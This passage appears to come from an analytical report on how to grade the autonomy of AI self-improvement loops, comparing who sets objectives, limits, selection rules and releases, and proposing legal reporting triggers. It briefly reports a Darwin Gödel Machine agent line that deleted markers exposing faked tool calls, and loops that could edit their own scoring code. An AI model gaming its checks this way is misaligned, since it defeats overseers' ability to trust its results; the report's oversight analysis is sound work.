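The average is a poor choice because it treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, while the grades only rank arrangements. If losing the last human check counted as a double step, the top grade would be worth 6, and Loop A would average 3.0 while Loop B stayed at 2.6. Weighting the functions doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of weights determines which loop is rated more autonomous. Counting the objective twice gives Loop A 2.3 and Loop B 2.7, but counting selection twice gives them 3.0 and 2.5.

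A loop's lowest grade measures how close it is to running without people anywhere. The scale for biomedical research agents uses this rule. It would be a bad rule for finding loops where nobody checks the changes, because it ranks Loop A below Loop B. Using the highest grade would catch Loop A, but it would give the same level to a loop where the machine chose the objective and people did everything else.

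Another weakness of a share is that it depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. If AI leads 2 of 10 tasks (level 4), its share is 20%. Splitting one of those two tasks into four, all still at level 4, raises the share to 5 of 13, or 38%. Splitting one of the other eight into four instead lowers it to 2 of 13, or 15%. The work is the same in all three cases. Anthropic's published share of 26% could change if the company redrew its list of tasks, unless it weights them by size. A share calculated from Epoch AI's list would probably be low, because Epoch AI divided the work that needs research judgment most finely, and AI leads little of that work.

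Weighting each task by the hours it would take a person removes most of this effect. If each of the ten tasks takes ten hours, AI leads 20 hours of work out of 100 before and after the split. But hours are a poor measure of control. Choosing a research direction might add only an afternoon to the total, yet determine what a hundred agents do for the next month.

A legal rule could refer to the functions directly instead of combining their grades. For example, a company might have to report any loop graded 5 for selection, and any loop graded 3 or above for both objective and search space. Loop A would meet the first condition because nobody checks what it keeps. Loop B would meet the second because AI helps decide what the loop is for and what it may change. This rule is longer than "report every loop at Level 3". But driving laws that make the manufacturer liable from Level 3 also tie the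 duty to a single function, watching the road.

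## Which human functions should define each level?

Each level of a scale needs some change in the human role to mark where it starts. In the driving levels, for example, Level 3 starts where the driver may stop watching the road. The scales for AI development use different human functions to mark their levels, and none comes with an explanation of what makes a function suitable. The three conditions proposed below for judging suitability are original analysis, as are the arguments that apply them and the grades in the later tables.

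A function that defines a level has to leave records, such as permission settings, test code, written instructions and logs of what people approved or refused, so that an outsider can tell who held it. Impressions aren't enough because people on the same team can disagree. When nine members of the *ZGCM-1* team rated how autonomously AI handled the evaluation of their model, seven chose L4, one chose L3 and one chose L1.

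Handing the function over also has to change the loop's reach, meaning the set of systems it could end up with. A loop starts from a system $x_0$ and moves in steps,

$$x_0 \to x_1 \to x_2 \to \dots \to x_n$$

where its limits must permit each step and its selection rule must keep each result. Its reach is every system at the end of some chain like this. Letting AI propose the variants may make the loop faster or take it down a better path, but the reach stays the same. The quality of the proposals still matters. Li and colleagues report that two agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine both aimed at finer-grained file editing, and that one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%. But a human engineer could have written either version under the same limits. Proposing is therefore a poor marker for a level, although AI has taken over more of it than of any other function. Running a test doesn't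 change the reach either. Choosing the test does, so that choice belongs with the selection rule.

Finally, a person who approves without looking shouldn't count as holding the function. One way to check is to ask whether the loop would keep the same variants if a button that always approves replaced the person. If it would, the machine already has the function. A company can test this in practice by occasionally slipping a known fault into the review queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice.

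### Setting the objective

The case for using the objective to define the top level has four steps:

1. A loop keeps the variants that score well on its measure of success.
2. Whoever chooses the measure therefore determines what kind of system the loop produces, even if they do nothing else.
3. Automatic checks can't correct a bad choice, because they compare variants against that same measure.
4. So a loop that chooses its own objective has taken over more than a loop that only does its own checking.

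The third step matters most. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which may also change the criteria. They describe the first as convergent and the second as "divergent in principle", because nothing outside the loop stays fixed.

The best objection to defining the top level by who sets the objective is that a person can set it and do almost nothing else. An interviewee in Der Spiegel (2026) says that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. That system would be extremely autonomous, but it wouldn't reach the top level because a person had set its objective.

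A scale should grade the broad aim separately from the sub-goals that the loop pursues on the way. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve AI systems, shows how with three settings, each leaving more of the problem for the agent to formulate than the last.

| Setting | What people specify | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-Guided | A named target, with feedback on it | How to raise the score |
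| Capability-Directed | An area to improve in, with no named test | Which problem to work on, and how to tell whether it is making progress |
| Open-General | No area and no test | Also which direction to improve in |

These differences are easy to record because they are part of the task's written specification. Even in the Open-General setting, an independent evaluation measures the final result, so the agent doesn't decide whether it has succeeded.

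Sub-goals are harder to trace. The ZGCM-1 team put an agent called ZGent into its meeting channels, where it summarised discussions and sent the resulting tasks to other agents. Such a task might come from a researcher's remark or from ZGent's interpretation of it. Budgets can help by showing which aims received resources, though not who decided. Mint reports that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the AI-driven part, the share was about 12%.

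Most of the handover to AI is also likely to involve sub-goals. The Decoder describes a future sketched by Anthropic in which people keep control of direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now and could hardly choose most of the sub-goals, though the company could still truthfully say that people set its direction.

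Setting the broad aim is therefore a good marker for a top level, but ratings on a scale that used only this marker would hardly change for years, so the scale also needs a separate grade for setting sub-goals.

### Defining the search space

Limits leave better records than objectives do. Permission settings, sandbox configurations and lists of the files an agent can edit all show what a loop may change. Limits also do well on the button test when software enforces them, because they then hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. A person has to act only when someone asks to widen them.

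The limits affect reach directly, since a loop can't keep a change that it can't try. They also determine how far anyone can trust the selection rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove a small result that shows why. Suppose that a variant's test score never differs from its true quality by more than $\varepsilon$, for any variant the loop may try. If the loop keeps the top scorer $\pi_S$, then

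$$0 \le \max_{\pi} V(\pi) - V(\pi_S) \le 2\varepsilon$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the true quality of variant $\pi$. Take $\varepsilon = 3$, and suppose that the best variant has a quality of 80. Its score is at least 77, so the top scorer also has at least 77. The top scorer's true quality is then at least 74, which is six points below the best at worst.

This guarantee covers only the variants inside the limits. If someone widens the limits to include the code that produces the score, the loop may find a variant with a perfect score and poor quality. The error is then far larger than 3, although nobody has changed the objective or the rule. One line of Darwin Gödel Machine agents produced such a variant by deleting the markers that exposed faked tool calls.

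The best objection is that the boundary depends on how a designer describes it. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) sorts the decisions in a piece of software into levels and treats autonomy as the authority to revise them. In its example, an agent that rewrites an eviction routine, the code that decides what to remove from a full store, makes a deeper change than a program that tunes the routine's settings. But a designer can widen the range of settings until tuning does what previously took a rewrite. The paper recommends choosing the boundary so that the decisions that go out of date fastest are the easiest to revise. This is good engineering, but it would undermine a scale based only on whether a loop had changed its own limits, because a company could set very wide limits at the start and truthfully report that its loop had never changed them.

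A scale can avoid this by comparing what the limits allow. One search space is wider than another if it includes everything in the other and more. Some pairs won't be comparable, but a few yes-or-no questions cover the important differences: whether the loop can change its own tests, change the rule that decides what to keep, or retrain the model it runs on. Li and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for individual changes, treating a new retry count as weak evidence that a system is redesigning itself and a new way of editing files as stronger evidence.

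A system that invented new kinds of change would be even harder to build. King mentions Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the 1970s and 1980s, which generated concepts and rules of thumb instead of only fitting predictions to data. He considers the problem of how a machine could transform the language it uses to represent a subject unresolved. It may be some time before more than a few systems reach the top grade for search space.

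### Selecting variants

Selection combines two jobs, judging each variant and writing the rule that judges them, and the arguments for each are quite different.

Defining the levels by who judges changes is appealing because a change affects the next round only if someone or something keeps it. A person who judges every variant can reject any of them, so the loop can reach only systems that a person would accept. Lu similarly defines autonomy by who selects and executes revisions.

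The argument assumes that the person looks, which becomes less plausible as the number of variants grows. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a loop much like the one Tan and colleagues built, in which a person can take over any of four supervising roles. It doesn't recommend putting people in the three operations underneath, which produce thousands of training records and replay proposed fixes, because a person there would be "the binding constraint rather than a source of judgement". The supervising roles involve few decisions, and those benefit most from human judgment.

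Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. But this review is a bottleneck, which puts pressure on developers to read faster, and an approval log wouldn't record how carefully they read. Having people judge each variant leaves records and limits how far the loop can go on its own, but a company can keep this function in name only more easily than any other.

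Writing the rule is more robust because the rule is a text that anyone can inspect, and it applies to every variant even when no one is present. The choice of rule also affects what the loop finds. Li and colleagues list the published results for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that chose parents by a greedy rule instead of the lottery. Its best agent scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the lottery, and 30% on Polyglot, compared with 38%. The Polyglot gap is again probably too large to be luck.

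The objection to relying on the rule is that its author can't foresee everything it will let through. The ZGCM-1 team faced this problem when it built its own test, ACE, which has 2,503 questions and profiles a model in two to three minutes. Language models drafted questions and scoring programs. Programs score 86% of the questions, and a separate model judges the rest. But the team found that models couldn't improve the test by themselves, because they could repeat earlier assumptions or overlook errors they shared. Human experts settled disagreements and approved any substantial change to the questions or the scoring.

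The person who writes the rule for judging variants must revise it when it fails and keep the loop from revising it alone, but doesn't have to predict every variant. This is fairly easy to check, because test code has a history of edits. Chen and colleagues consider a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review the most consequential case in their classification. A scale should therefore have one boundary where people stop judging each variant, and a more important one where they stop controlling the rule.

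### Deploying the result

A release has advantages over the other candidates as a marker. It has a date and usually leaves a trail of approvals. Most harm to outsiders requires a release, and releases are rare enough compared with changes that a person has time to look at each one. Deciding every release is therefore a check that people can realistically carry out.

A company can use an AI system internally to develop the next one, so the loop could run for a year and produce ten generations without a release. Letting the AI make release decisions would change who outside the company gets the result, but it would not extend the loop.

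It seems cleaner to count internal adoption as selection and to reserve "deployment" for use outside the loop. Including internal use in deployment would fix the problem, but it would make deployment almost identical to selection, because keeping a variant means adopting it for the next round. Under the narrower definition, deployment doesn't belong among the functions that define levels for an improvement loop, though it might still serve as a separate trigger in law.

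### Grading four loops

The grades below run from 0, where people do the whole job, to 3, where the machine does.

| Grade | Objective | Search space | Selection | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People set the aim and the sub-goals | People list what may change | People judge each variant | People decide on the release and carry it out |
| 1 | The system picks minor sub-goals | People set outer limits; the system may try anything inside them | People judge the important variants; a rule handles the rest | People decide; the system carries it out |
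| 2 | People set only the aim | The system asks for wider limits; people agree or refuse | People write the rule; a program judges every variant | The system makes routine releases; people decide the rest |
| 3 | The system picks the aim | The system redraws its limits | The system writes the rule | The system releases whatever passes |

Neural architecture search, the oldest of the four cases, automates the search for a good neural network layout. People supply a set of building blocks, such as types and sizes of layer. A program assembles candidate networks, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives it as an example of "weak" self-improvement, which optimises within a fixed framework and eventually brings diminishing returns.

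The other cases are the Darwin Gödel Machine, the ZGCM-1 workflow, and everyday development at Anthropic, where agents write most of the code and people choose the directions. The Anthropic case excludes special projects such as the one in which Claude agents designed every experiment. None of the developers assigned these grades.

| Function | Neural architecture search | Darwin Gödel Machine | ZGCM-1 workflow | Anthropic's everyday work |
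|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | **0:** people name the task and the score to raise | **2:** people chose the tests; a model chose each weakness to fix | **1:** people chose what the model was for; agents chose steps in routine work | **1:** people choose problems and goals; agents choose some of the steps |
| Search space | **0:** people list the building blocks and how they may connect | **1:** agents could rewrite their own code in any way, but not the model or the archive | **2:** agents adapted most kinds of work and referred major changes to people | **1:** agents may edit much of the code, inside limits that a monitor enforces |
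| Selection | **2:** a program keeps variants by a rule that people wrote | **2:** a program ran the tests and the lottery that people wrote | **1:** automatic tests handled routine work; people chose the architecture | **0:** people review the code before adopting it |
| Deployment | **0:** people decide whether to use the winner | **0:** people put no agent to work on real software | **1:** agents handled the mechanics; the team published the model | **0:** people decide what ships |

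Some of these cells are debatable. The ZGCM-1 column averages 11 kinds of work that were graded separately. The team gave L4 to running experiments and to deployment, L2 to designing the architecture and the learning algorithms, and L3 to the other seven. An L3 in data acquisition means, for example, that agents look for new sources but refer those needing extra authorisation or significant spending to people. Search space therefore gets a 2, although a 0 would suit the architecture work, where agents ran variants that people had specified.

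The Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 1 for search space is also disputable. Li and colleagues treat its tools and workflows as a boundary that the agents modified, which might justify a 2 or more. The score here is lower because the outer limits stayed fixed, however much the agents changed within them.

The grade of 0 for selection at Anthropic depends on reviewers reading what they approve. If they approve work without judging it, the grade would be at least 2. The 0 may also be too low for experiments, where agents probably discard many variants before a person sees any.

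### Is there a fixed order?

If loops always handed over functions in the same order, one loop in any pair would be graded at least as high as the other on every function. This holds for three of the six pairs. On every function, the Darwin Gödel Machine matches or exceeds both neural architecture search and Anthropic's everyday work, and the ZGCM-1 workflow matches or exceeds Anthropic's everyday work.

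The other three pairs cross, meaning each system is ahead of the other on at least one function. In neural architecture search, people gave up judging variants but kept control of the whole objective and the list of permitted changes. Anthropic, by contrast, let agents choose some of the steps and edit most of the code, while people still judged the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is ahead of the ZGCM-1 workflow on objective and selection but behind it on search space and deployment. Both of these crossings would remain if any single cell changed by one grade. The crossing between neural architecture search and the ZGCM-1 workflow is weaker because it depends on a one-grade difference in selection.

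Four cases are enough to rule out a fixed order, because a single solid crossing would do that. They are far too few to show how common each order is.

The difference seems to come from the quality of the score. In neural architecture search, a program can measure each network's performance, and a bad network wastes little more than computing time, so people could safely stop judging variants long before any machine could choose an objective. A company's code has no single score, and a bad change may break something that other staff rely on, so people keep judging changes until review becomes too slow.

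The four cases do show some order in which functions are automated first and last. In all four, software proposes the variants, at least for much of the work, while people keep the broad aim and the decision to release. This agrees with the expectations of the AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D*. They considered engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas and predicted that near-term automation would focus on coding. *MetaRSI / RSI2* predicts a similar division in an unfamiliar field, with a person keeping the scheduling decisions while the high-volume operations run automatically. It describes human involvement as "a waypoint on the path to autonomy".

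The order is unclear for the functions in between: sub-goals, search space and selection. Current loops differ mostly in these functions.

### The same loops on published scales

These loops have the following levels on published scales, based on a reasonable reading of each definition. ZGCM-1's developers rated their workflow on their own scale, and Anthropic rated its own on Epoch AI's scale.

| Scale | Neural architecture search | Darwin Gödel Machine | ZGCM-1 workflow | Anthropic's everyday work |
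|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AL0–AL5 | AL5 for the search itself | AL5 for a run | About AL2 for architecture, AL4 or AL5 for running experiments | Mostly AL3, with 26% at AL4 |
| *ZGCM-1*, L1–L5 | L2 | L4 | L2 to L4, mostly L3 | Mostly L3 |
| Chen and colleagues, three steps | Human on the loop | Human on the loop | Mostly human on the loop | Human in the loop |

Neural architecture search ranks above Anthropic's everyday work on Epoch AI's scale and below it on the ZGCM-1 scale. Epoch AI's scale measures how much of a task happens without a person, and the search runs unattended. The ZGCM-1 scale assigns L2 to systems that follow a procedure people specified, which describes the search well.

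Even the L2 rating is uncertain. For architecture design, the ZGCM-1 rubric gives L4 to an AI that, within set targets and resources, "autonomously searches, implements, trains, and validates architectures through multiple iterations". Read literally, this includes a program that samples from a menu of layers. The general definition and the architecture-design definition rate this program two levels apart because neither specifies who wrote the menu.

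Chen and colleagues' scheme places most of these cases at the same step. Its middle step can describe both a program that arranges neural network layers and a team of agents that trains a language model.

### Which scale for which purpose

No single scale can rank all four loops without hiding a human function or assigning each function a weight. But a scale can still work if its users need only part of the ranking.

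In published research, people almost always keep control of the broad aim and the release, so scales that depend on those functions put very different systems at the same level. Scales based on who controls the search space and the selection rule distinguish these systems better. The cleanest comparisons change only one function at a time. *RSI-Env* makes the brief less specific while keeping the environment and the main pool of resources the same, so a ladder for the objective works there. This approach is compatible with Sienicki and Sienicki's requirement that any claim of autonomous self-improvement specify the degree and location of human involvement.

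Epoch AI's scale suits tracking a single company over time because the company compares each task's rating with the same task's rating a few months earlier. The scale therefore doesn't have to rank different tasks, such as neural architecture search and code review, correctly against each other. The ZGCM-1 team similarly concluded from its own ratings that autonomy is better described task by task than as one level for the whole workflow. But AL4 needs a supplement because it depends on a person approving the output. A company could publish how often reviewers reject or change AI-led work and how many planted faults they catch. If reviewers came to reject almost nothing while still missing planted faults, much of the AL4 work would really be AL5.

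For setting legal duties, a whole-loop level is the least suitable, because a company would have a reason to keep, in name only, whichever human function set the threshold. Levels A2 to A5 of Dobrin and Chmiel's scale could help, since they grade a single function, approval, in a clear order, but approval is also the easiest function to fake.

A legal duty would be harder to avoid if it depended on what the loop can change. For example, a law could require a report on any loop that can edit its own tests, selection rule or outer limits without a person's agreement. An inspector could check this from permission settings and the edit history of the test code, without judging whether a reviewer was paying attention. The law would have to list these components, or a company could define its limits so widely that the loop never needed to exceed them.

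Such a rule would miss some dangerous loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine would probably fall outside it, because people kept the agents from changing its tests, random selection procedure and outer limits. A loop that applied a badly written human rule to a million variants would also fall outside it. A separate duty on releases would catch some of these cases before outsiders used the result, but it wouldn't apply to a system that the company kept for its own research.
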